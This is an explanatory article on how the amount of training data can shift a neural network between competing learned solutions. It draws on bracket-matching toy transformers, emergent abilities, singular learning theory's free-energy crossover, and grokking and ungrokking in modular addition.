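# Can more training data switch a model from one way of behaving to a competing one?

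## Different solutions to the same training data

Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples. Two networks can learn the same examples equally well but reach their answers in different ways, and the difference may not show until they meet inputs unlike those in training. Which way a network learns depends on its design, its training data and chance. Researchers have studied the effect of the data in small artificial tasks, where they can check closely what a network does, and in language models, the large networks behind chatbots. This matters for AI safety because developers rely heavily on tests to judge their models. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that standard tests cannot give enough assurance, since two models with the same scores may behave differently in new situations.

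### How training works

A network passes its input through layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The loss is the average penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Training usually lowers the loss by gradient descent. For a small batch of examples, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch. Each update is called a training step. The weights start at random values and the examples come in random order, so two runs with the same data and design still differ. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

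Developers train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples that show the desired behaviour. In training on human preferences, people compare the model's answers, and further updates make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that all these methods work by shaping the data, and so steer the model's behaviour only indirectly.

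Training data rarely determine completely which model a training procedure will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a procedure "underspecified" when it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples of the kind used in training. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged images. The same happened with models that detect eye disease when they were tested on pictures from a type of camera not used in training.

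### One task, two rules

Image classifiers show that models differ, but it is hard to say what each one does instead. A much smaller task makes this visible. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to answer True or False to a string of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

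- Equal-Count answers True if the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nested answers True if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length ℓ. Equal-Count requires o(ℓ) = c(ℓ), and Nested additionally requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

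The string "(())" satisfies both the Equal-Count and Nested rules, and "((()" satisfies neither. The string ")(" satisfies Equal-Count because it has one bracket of each kind, but it breaks Nested because after the first symbol there are more closing brackets than opening ones. Li and colleagues left all strings on which the rules disagree out of the training data, so nothing in training favoured either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training.

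The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 separating strings. One group accepted nearly all of these strings, as Equal-Count requires, and another rejected most of them, as Nested requires. A small third group of 18 networks followed a cruder rule, First-Symbol, and accepted any separating string that began with an opening bracket. Not all the networks followed a rule perfectly. Sixty-six accepted every separating string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, including only three that rejected them all. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) later trained 100 new networks on the original data (and others on altered data) and again found two groups, with Equal-Count the larger.

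The outcome depends partly on the network's design. Networks with one layer never learned Nested, while those with two layers tended towards it. Weight decay, a routine penalty that pulls weights towards zero, also shifted the balance, though in different directions at different depths. Much of the remaining variation comes from chance. The share of separating strings a network rejected could change by more than 90 percentage points when only the starting weights or the order of the training examples changed.

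A solution is a way of computing answers that a network has learned in training. Competing solutions fit the training data about equally well but disagree on some other inputs. We can identify which solution a network has learned from its behaviour on these separating inputs.

Networks trained on language can also learn different rules from the same data. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different results for "My unicorn that can wait does move", where the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Can my unicorn that wait does move?" Li and colleagues trained 79 networks on this task and found groups that followed each rule.

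### Four meanings of "more data"

Li and colleagues trained each network on 200,000 distinct bracket strings, presenting each string five times, for a million presentations in total. The difference between presentations and distinct strings matters for any claim about "more data", which could refer to growth in at least four quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that each update uses 100 strings, and call a string balanced if it satisfies both rules.

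| | Distinct strings (n) | Updates (t) | Tasks (M) | Share of balanced strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000, each seen five times | 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| More distinct examples | 1,000,000, each seen once | 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| More training steps | 200,000, each seen ten times | 20,000 | 1 | 50% |
| More kinds of task | 200,000, half of them with a different question, such as whether the string exceeds 20 symbols | 10,000 | 2 | 50% |
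| A larger share of one kind | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 80% |

Each row changes one quantity and holds the other three fixed, but something else changes too. When n grows at a fixed t, the network trains on each string less often, which makes individual strings harder to memorize. When M grows at a fixed n, each task has fewer examples. When the share of balanced strings rises from 50% to 80%, their number rises from 100,000 to 160,000 and the number of unbalanced strings falls to 40,000. An experiment that varies the share therefore needs further controls to show whether the proportion or the count caused the result.

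The number of tasks can affect what a model learns in a way that the number of examples does not. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on rows of coloured cells, using a lookup table to determine the cells' next state. If every sequence uses the same table, the network can store that table in its weights. With several tables, it has to infer which one applies from the earlier part of each sequence.

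### What counts as a switch

A switch occurs when a competing solution replaces the one that had determined a model's answers. It may be sudden or gradual.

Researchers can look for a switch within a single training run by testing the same network on separating inputs as training proceeds. Li and colleagues saw apparent switches in single-layer networks trained without weight decay. Many of the networks that ended up following Equal-Count first went through a phase in which their answers to separating strings matched First-Symbol, even though they already classified strings like those in the training data almost perfectly. The evidence for this phase is partly indirect because the researchers could check answers to individual strings at only five saved points in each run.

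Researchers who compare amounts of data train a new network from scratch for each n or each mixture, so no network literally drops one solution for another. The data instead affects which solution training ends with. The seed affects this too, so a claim that more data "causes a switch" is often a claim about how many runs end with each solution. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 networks on the question task at each of several mixtures. The question examples were always ambiguous, but other sentences in the data had structures that favoured either the main-clause rule or the first-auxiliary rule. When 10% of those sentences favoured the main-clause rule, some networks followed the first-auxiliary rule throughout and others followed the main-clause rule in 80 to 100% of test cases. Even when all of those sentences favoured the main-clause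 rule, some networks still ended up with the first-auxiliary rule, so a single run at each mixture could easily mislead.

A change in which solution the data favour does not guarantee that a trained network will switch to it. Bayesian statistics makes "favour" precise through the posterior, which is the weight that each setting of the network deserves given the data. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to restore them. Its main solutions look like regular polygons when drawn. Theory predicted that the posterior would shift from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 examples, and samples from the posterior showed the shift between 600 and 700. Yet when the researchers trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, they never saw one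 move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They acknowledge that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Many reports of abrupt change in language models concern "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are roughly independent, its chance of a point is p⁵. As p rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. But the model is improving steadily, since its expected number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

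Their evidence fits the argument well. When they scored the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition by counting wrong symbols instead of wholly correct answers, the jump vanished. More test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. Pooling questions of different difficulty can also create a false threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends a continuous score and separate results for easy and hard items before anyone claims a jump.

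Some jumps appear even on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on exam questions through training and found that it began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, for the probability of the correct choice and for the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted scores against model size rather than pretraining loss. The threshold could also be a bend in a smooth curve.

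Zhao and colleagues give stronger evidence, because they trained many networks at each size. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Across 200 seeds, the results formed two clusters, success and failure. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the difference between individual networks is real. The proportion of successes rose gradually with network size. Anyone who trained one network per size would have seen a sudden jump at whatever size the network happened to succeed, so the apparent size threshold is largely an accident of sampling.

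Baherwani and colleagues followed individual training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so a jump could have taken up to 1,000 steps. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. When the researchers took the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each part of the network draws on) from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one, most of the gain appeared at once, which a scoring rule cannot produce. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

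Studies of switches should record a model's output probabilities, over several seeds, on inputs where the competing behaviors differ. They should treat sudden change as a separate finding, because a switch can be slow and sudden change can occur without a switch.

### Hard cases

Some networks blend two solutions. Zhao and colleagues trained three-layer networks on a mixture in which 90% of the sentences favoured the main-clause rule, and found that the networks' scores on the question test clustered around 70%, so neither rule fully determined their answers. Such a network is best described by the share of separating inputs on which it follows each rule. If that share changes steadily as the training data grow, the switch is gradual. An overall percentage can be misleading, however. A bracket network that rejects 55% of separating strings could be mixing Equal-Count and Nested, or it could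 be following First-Symbol on every string, because about 55% of those strings begin with a closing bracket. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the network's answers to individual strings.

The First-Symbol networks also raise the problem of dormant solutions, which are present but not expressed. On training data, the First-Symbol rule gets only half of the unbalanced strings right, so a network that relied on it there could not reach 99% accuracy. These networks must use something else for familiar strings and First-Symbol for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the network has learned to suppress it only on familiar input. Under the definition used here, a solution does not govern the network's behavior while it is dormant. It counts as a switch if further training makes the network express that solution, but not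 if a differently worded prompt does, since the weights are unchanged.

We cannot answer the question from internal traces alone. Li and colleagues found one kind of attention pattern mainly in networks that followed Nested, but disabling attention in networks with that pattern made them follow Nested more closely.

A model may also improve at a skill without replacing a competing solution. Before the Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly over the text and gave the right token hardly any probability. This fitted repeated sequences in the training text worse than what replaced it, so it was not a competing solution, and the change was ordinary learning, however sudden. The addition networks, by contrast, had all trained until their performance on sums of up to 35 digits levelled off, and the ones that failed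 at 40 digits had found another way to fit much the same data.

The phrase "about equally well" leaves some room for judgement. In the network that Chen and colleagues studied, the pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and the hexagon 0.048. That gap matters little over a hundred examples but a good deal over several thousand, so two solutions can be close competitors on a small dataset but not on a larger one.

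## Why the preferred solution can depend on the amount of data

A small advantage in loss adds up over many examples. In the tiny network that Chen and colleagues studied, the hexagon fits the average example slightly better than the pentagon, so its total lead grows in proportion to the number of examples. The pentagon's advantage is that it is simpler, but this advantage grows much more slowly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory quantifies both advantages and so predicts the amount of data at which they cancel out.

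### The score of a single setting

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each setting of the network's weights before any data arrive. Each example multiplies that plausibility by the probability that the network, with those weights, assigns to the example. For many networks, including language models, the loss L is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities (all logarithms here are natural), so n examples multiply the prior plausibility by exp(−nL).

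Suppose the losses of two settings differ by 0.02 per example. After 100 examples, the odds in favor of the better one have grown by a factor of e², about 7. After 1,000 examples, the factor is e²⁰, nearly 500 million. If the two settings started out equally plausible and nothing else mattered, the better one would be favored from the first example, and more data would only strengthen that preference.

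### Why simplicity counts

Many different settings of a neural network compute the same function, so a solution is a region of settings rather than a single one. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) gives the example of a common type of unit that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling everything that enters such a unit and halving everything that leaves it doesn't change the function the network computes. The posterior probability of a solution is the sum over all the settings in its region, so a solution with many nearly equivalent settings around it starts with an advantage over one that needs every weight to be exactly right.

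Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure this as follows. Take the best setting in a region and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and in the simplest case it does so as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many settings still qualify even under a strict tolerance.

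Two toy losses with two weights show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², which rises in every direction from the origin, the area within tolerance ε is proportional to ε, so the coefficient λ is 1 and halving the tolerance halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient at the origin is 1/4, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. The coefficient can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error.

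In a classical statistical model, where every setting of the weights gives a different function and the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, λ is always half the number of weights, d/2, so it is the same for every solution. Neural networks are "singular" models, in which λ can be smaller than d/2, can differ between two solutions of the same network, and also depends on the data distribution. λ measures simplicity in a technical sense that may not match what a person would find simple.

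### The free energy

The two ingredients combine in a short calculation. With n examples, a setting whose loss is ε above the minimum has its plausibility reduced by a factor exp(−nε). If ε is much smaller than 1/n, the reduction is negligible. If ε is many times 1/n, almost nothing remains. The settings that count are thus roughly those within 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this by exp(−nL) gives the region's share of the posterior, up to constants. Minus the logarithm of that share is a score called the free energy, a name borrowed from physics:

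F ≈ nL + λ log n

A lower score means a higher posterior probability. The first term increases with the region's errors and the second with its complexity. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise under certain technical conditions and adds smaller terms. One grows like log log n, and the others, including the effect of the prior, stay bounded.

A region's probability falls exponentially as its score rises. A region whose score is lower by 1 is e times as probable, and one whose score is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable. The region with the lowest score therefore holds nearly all the probability, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes contributions from other regions as "exponentially suppressed". Statisticians have long used such scores to choose between separate models. Chen and colleagues call the comparison between regions of a single network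 "internal model selection".

In a classical model, the posterior gradually narrows around one answer as the amount of data grows. Watanabe (2024) writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the posterior of a singular model instead jumps from one neighbourhood to another. The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy does not necessarily predict new data best.

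### When preference passes from one solution to another

Let A be a simple solution and B a more accurate but more complex one, so that L_A > L_B and λ_B > λ_A. B has the lower score when

nL_B + λ_B log n < nL_A + λ_A log n.

Collecting the losses on one side and the coefficients on the other gives

n / log n > (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B).

The right-hand side, which is the additional complexity of B divided by the accuracy it gains, does not change with n. The left-hand side increases steadily once n is above about 3, so it passes the right-hand side once and stays above it. The posterior favours A below this crossover point and B above it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same inequality to models that learn human values, with a simple misaligned solution as A.

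| B compared with A | What more data does to the posterior |
|---|---|
| Lower loss, higher λ | Favours A at first and B beyond the crossover point: one switch |
| Equal loss, higher λ | Favours A throughout, more and more strongly |
| Lower loss, lower λ | Favours B throughout, more and more strongly |

When the losses are equal, the odds in favour of A grow as n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. If the coefficients differ by 1.5, ten times as much data multiplies the odds by about 32. If B has even a slightly lower loss, this eventually reverses because n grows faster than log n, but the reversal may require a very large amount of data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to abstract computing machines, describes both situations. Among machines that solve a task perfectly, more data increasingly favours the one with the smaller coefficient. However, an imperfect machine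 with a small coefficient may dominate all of them at small to moderate n.

The loss in these formulas is the loss on the kind of data used in training. Two rules that disagree only on inputs missing from that data have equal loss if the network can carry out both perfectly. This is true of Equal-Count and Nested, the two rules for bracket strings. Adding more strings of the same kind cannot make their losses differ and can only strengthen the preference for the rule with the lower coefficient.

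A few separating strings change this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training string in a thousand separates the two rules and follows Nested, that Equal-Count has a loss of 5 on each such string, and that Nested's coefficient is higher by 10. The average losses then differ by 0.005, the right-hand side of the inequality is 2,000, and the crossover comes at roughly 19,800 strings, about 20 of which separate the rules. If a larger share of the strings separated the rules, the crossover would come at a smaller n. Repeating the same strings would not have this effect, because n counts independent examples and the formula does not include training steps.

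### The pentagon and the hexagon

The network of Chen and colleagues is small enough that we can put real numbers into the inequality. Only one of its six inputs is active in any example, with a value between 0 and 1. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, and a bias, an adjustable number added to the corresponding output. In the hexagon, all six inputs have arrows, spaced evenly around a circle, while in the pentagon only five do and the sixth input has no effect on the network's output.

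The model has 18 adjustable numbers, and a classical model of this size would have a coefficient of half that, or 9. Rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, which removes one direction from the count and gives the hexagon a coefficient of 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions from the count and gives a coefficient of 14/2, or 7.

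The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819, a difference of 0.02055. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 1.5 / 0.02055, or about 73, and n / log n reaches 73 at the crossover, n ≈ 445. If the difference in loss were half as large, the crossover would move to about 1,010.

This leaves out the constant terms. The researchers used a prior that makes large weights less plausible, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon. They estimate that this raises the hexagon's free energy by 2.75 relative to the pentagon's, which moves the predicted crossover from n = 445 to n = 601. The next table shows the balance at several values of n. A positive balance favours the pentagon.

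| n | Hexagon's gain in accuracy | Its cost in complexity | Its cost under the prior | Balance | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 16 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 500 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 2.8 | +1.8 | 6 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 601 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | even |
| 700 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 2.8 | −1.8 | 6 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | −7.4 | about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon |

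The losses and coefficients hardly differ, and yet an increase from 500 to 700 examples reverses the odds.

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew network settings at random in proportion to their posterior probability, using ten datasets at each n, and sorted the results by the number of corners. The observed shift, between 600 and 700 examples, agrees well with the formula, particularly since they derived both losses and both coefficients from theory instead of fitting them to the samples. Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the match there. The handicap of 2.75 is also an approximation, based on the assumption that the prior accounts for most of the constant terms and on a minimum value for the pentagon, whose unused bias can be any negative number. A higher value for the pentagon would move the predicted crossover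 to a smaller n.

### A large-n formula at moderate n

The formula for the free energy holds in the limit of large n, but a crossover happens at a specific n that may be modest. Chen and colleagues call this a "fundamental tension" and accept that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is accurate enough in a given case. In their network, the constant terms moved the crossover by about a third for one pair of shapes and by less, from 327 to 380, for another pair, a square and the pentagon.

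A different prior can have a larger effect. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, point out that changing the prior can delay a switch or eliminate it. It can also create a switch where the table of cases shows none. For example, suppose two solutions have equal loss, but the prior gives the more complex one a head start of 5 points. If the complex solution's coefficient is higher by 1.5, the simpler solution overtakes it once 1.5 log n exceeds 5, at about n = 28, so the switch runs from complex to simple.

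The problem grows with the size of the network. Watanabe notes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. Calculating a crossover for a large language model would require the loss and the coefficient of each competing solution, including those that training has not yet reached. The formula is therefore currently more useful for showing the direction a change could take than for predicting the n at which it will happen.

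### From Bayesian statistics to gradient descent

Developers train models with gradient descent rather than by sampling from a posterior. Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights and responds only to the slope at the current point. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, observes that there is little reason in advance to expect it to reach solutions with low coefficients, although a growing number of experiments suggest that it does.

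Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues relate n to training time through a working hypothesis that gradient descent at step t behaves like the posterior at some n that increases with t. This is natural when every update uses fresh examples, because the number of examples seen grows with each step. It is less natural when training repeatedly passes over a fixed dataset, because t rises while n stays the same. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explicitly decline to equate sample size with training time. In their account, the theory ranks the solutions, and the training dynamics determine when, if ever, the network moves between them.

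Chen and colleagues propose a more cautious link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever a network moves from one solution to another during training, the posterior also crosses over between the same two solutions at some dataset size n. The reverse need not hold, since a crossover in the posterior may have no counterpart in training, for instance if the two regions lie far apart or the path between them passes through parameter settings with high loss.

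The evidence for the hypothesis comes from the same toy network. The researchers started training near a high-loss square to make changes more likely, and saw networks move between types of square and from a square to a pentagon. Each move lowered the loss and raised the estimated coefficient, as a crossover requires. The free-energy formula also predicted a crossover for most of the moves, but the analysis was inconclusive for two moves between squares. The estimates of λ are rough. The researchers obtain them by disturbing the trained weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises, and for some of the squares the result was negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient.

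The missing move from pentagon to hexagon is compatible with the hypothesis, which only supports inferences from training to the posterior. Forecasting a switch requires the opposite inference, and this example casts doubt on it because the formula already favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 at the 1,000 examples used in training. The experiment also does not show how varying n would change the final solutions of many independent runs. Elliott and colleagues state that nobody has yet formally characterised the relation between the posterior and the endpoints of gradient descent.

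One reason ordinary training can differ from the Bayesian ideal is that it can get stuck in a local minimum, which cannot happen to the idealised Bayesian process. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory of how a component of transformers emerges with networks trained in the usual way, and the two agree partly because the researchers discarded the runs that got stuck. Optimisation can also do better than Bayesian learning. Buhot and Gordon's *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning* is a theoretical study of finding the one direction in which a cloud of points forms two clusters. It found that the quality of the Bayesian answer can jump at a certain number of examples per dimension. Close to the jump, minimising a specially designed cost function gave good answers that Bayesian learning could not reach.

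### What the noise in training can do

Small batches make gradient descent noisy, and this noise may be why complexity matters. Larsson analyses an idealised version that adds random kicks of equal average strength in all directions to the descent. Once the loss is zero, the slope no longer moves the weights, but the noise still moves them among the zero-loss settings. In the earlier example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Away from the point where they cross, the coefficient is 1/2 on the first line and 1/4 on the second. According to the calculation, a network that starts on the first line drifts to the crossing, moves onto the second line and stays there.

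The pull is generally towards regions with lower coefficients, and it becomes extremely strong close to them. In the equal-loss case, this would move the network from a complex solution to a simpler one as training continues, even with no new data. However, Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to the limit described, and real training noise is not the same in all directions. It is also not yet known how this result, which concerns a fixed dataset, relates to the large-n theory.

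Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking, a late jump from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones, as a change of this kind. In the small networks they studied, both solutions fit the training examples almost perfectly, but the memorising solution has the higher coefficient. This fits poorly with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If the solution that generalises has both the lower coefficient and the lower loss on new data, it belongs in the bottom row of the table of cases, where the leading terms allow no crossover. In that case, either the smaller terms produce a crossover, or some changes during training have no Bayesian antecedent.

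### Tests beyond the toy autoencoder

Elliott and colleagues applied the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, placing the cheese more often in the top-left corner than elsewhere. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner and took the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the shortfall from the best possible reward dropped quickly and the estimated coefficient rose. Over 25 networks, the coefficient averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Transformers trained on regression problems have also moved from a lower-coefficient solution to a higher-coefficient one.

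These results appear in the order that the theory predicts, but other theories predict the same order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, discusses singular learning theory alongside an account called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In that account, simplified networks without nonlinear units learn different components of the task at different speeds, which produces long plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss and a progression from simple to complex functions. Because this account doesn't involve a posterior, loss that falls in steps as complexity rises is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation in particular. Predicting when a change occurs would be a harder test.

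Training settings complicate such predictions because the free-energy formula has no term for them. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier on the same dataset with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (the degree to which an update continues in the direction of earlier ones). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks reached a training loss close to zero.

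Lakkapragada tried to predict directly how long a network takes to change solutions. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on energy, and Lakkapragada predicted that this time would likewise depend exponentially on the change in free energy. The first test used a standard task for studying grokking, in which networks add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Of 500 networks, 168 went from memorising to generalising. Among these, the relation sloped in the expected direction, but free energy explained little of the variation in time. The second test used 60 networks of the kind that form polygons. The slope had the wrong sign, and it changed sign when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to decide when a transition had occurred. Lakkapragada judged this test inconclusive.

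The weak results may be partly due to what was measured. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier the molecules must cross, not just on the difference in energy between start and finish. Similarly, comparing the free energies of two solutions can show which is more probable under the posterior, but it gives no information about the barrier between them. Lakkapragada proposes estimating these barriers next, which would allow a more direct test.

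## Memorising, shortcuts and general rules

The clearest evidence on how the amount of data affects a switch comes from modular addition, the task used in Lakkapragada's timing experiment. A network receives two whole numbers smaller than a prime p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113, the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions exist, so researchers can train a network on some and test it on the others.

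### Grokking

A model can answer the training questions by memorising each answer separately or by finding a rule that works for every pair. Memorising doesn't help with questions outside the training set. Networks often memorise quickly and find the rule much later. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on 2,000 of the questions. It answered all of these correctly within 500 steps but took about 3,500 steps to answer the unseen questions correctly too. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy grokking.

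Researchers have taken such networks apart and know the rule they end up with. As Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe it, the network turns each number into an angle. A full turn stands for 113, so adding two angles takes care of the remainder, much as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

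cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

summed over a few whole numbers k. The right answer scores 1, the maximum, for every k. A wrong answer can come close for one k. With k = 20, an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998, but with k = 30 it scores −0.997, so the sum tells it apart from the right one.

### Why more data favours the rule

A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. This requires larger logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and larger logits generally require larger weights. Weight decay discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two solutions both fit the training data, the total of loss and penalty falls if the network relies more on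 the efficient one.

This explains the jump, and a second assumption, that the rule takes longer to learn, explains why it comes late. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training questions. When the first table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When it was more efficient and learned equally fast, the two losses fell together. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

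Memorising takes more weight as the dataset grows, because each additional example is another answer to store. The general rule already covers new examples, so it takes the same weight however many there are. With only a few examples, storing the answers takes less weight than the rule. At some larger, critical dataset size, the two solutions are equally efficient. In the crossover condition from singular learning theory, each solution has a fixed complexity and only the effect of its errors grows with the dataset. Here the weight needed for memorising itself grows, which may be why that condition fits grokking poorly.

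To measure how large the weights must be for each solution, Varma and colleagues needed networks that used only one. They obtained pure memorisers by giving the training questions random answers, so that there was no rule to find. To obtain networks that used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the angle calculation. As n grew, the memorisers needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while the networks using the rule did not. However, results varied a great deal between seeds, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than networks using the rule.

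### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If the account is right, a network that has learned the rule should return to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal of grokking, which they call ungrokking, before they looked for it.

They first trained networks on all 12,769 questions, then continued on a random subset of 390 to 1,494 of them (about 3% to 12%), with the answers unchanged. They tried seven subset sizes, with ten seeds for each. Accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the remaining questions fell to almost zero with the smallest subsets, settled near 70% in some runs with 800 to 1,000 questions, and stayed high with larger subsets. The theory also implied that the strength of the weight decay should not matter, since it affects both solutions alike. The curves for different strengths did almost coincide. Nine other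 tasks gave similar results, with a few exceptions.

Ungrokking is the cleanest evidence that the amount of data, rather than training time, decides whether a network memorises or uses the general rule. Training new networks on different amounts of data does not easily separate the two effects, because a network that is still memorising at a small n might have found the rule after more steps. In the ungrokking experiment, the network starts with the rule and loses it after further training on a smaller subset of the data. The rule still answers every question in that subset correctly, so longer training alone gives no reason for the network to lose it, and the relevant change is the smaller n.

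Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but there was no new material here. It is also unlikely that the networks had memorised all 12,769 answers and then forgot the ones that were left out, because the starting networks relied almost entirely on the angle calculation. After the change, their final training loss was lower than that of networks trained on the same subsets from scratch, so they were not stuck with a poor fit.

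The second effect concerns networks trained near the critical size. According to the theory, either one solution wins outright there, or the network ends up with a mixture and answers only some of the unseen questions correctly. To see which occurs, Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 questions (12% to 16%). At least six ended with a clear mixture after a late jump, which they call semi-grokking, and one of these had a test accuracy of 83%.

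This evidence is weaker because it comes from only six of 200 runs, and many other runs paused at a middling accuracy before improving. One network trained on 1,532 questions stayed near 55% for ten million steps and then reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the six would have done the same with more time.

The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A new network reached about 70% with some 2,000 questions, while networks that had already learned the rule settled at that level with fewer than half as many. Learning the rule therefore takes more data than keeping it, and Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Predicting a switch would require knowing what the network had learned before as well as n.

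### How firm is the threshold?

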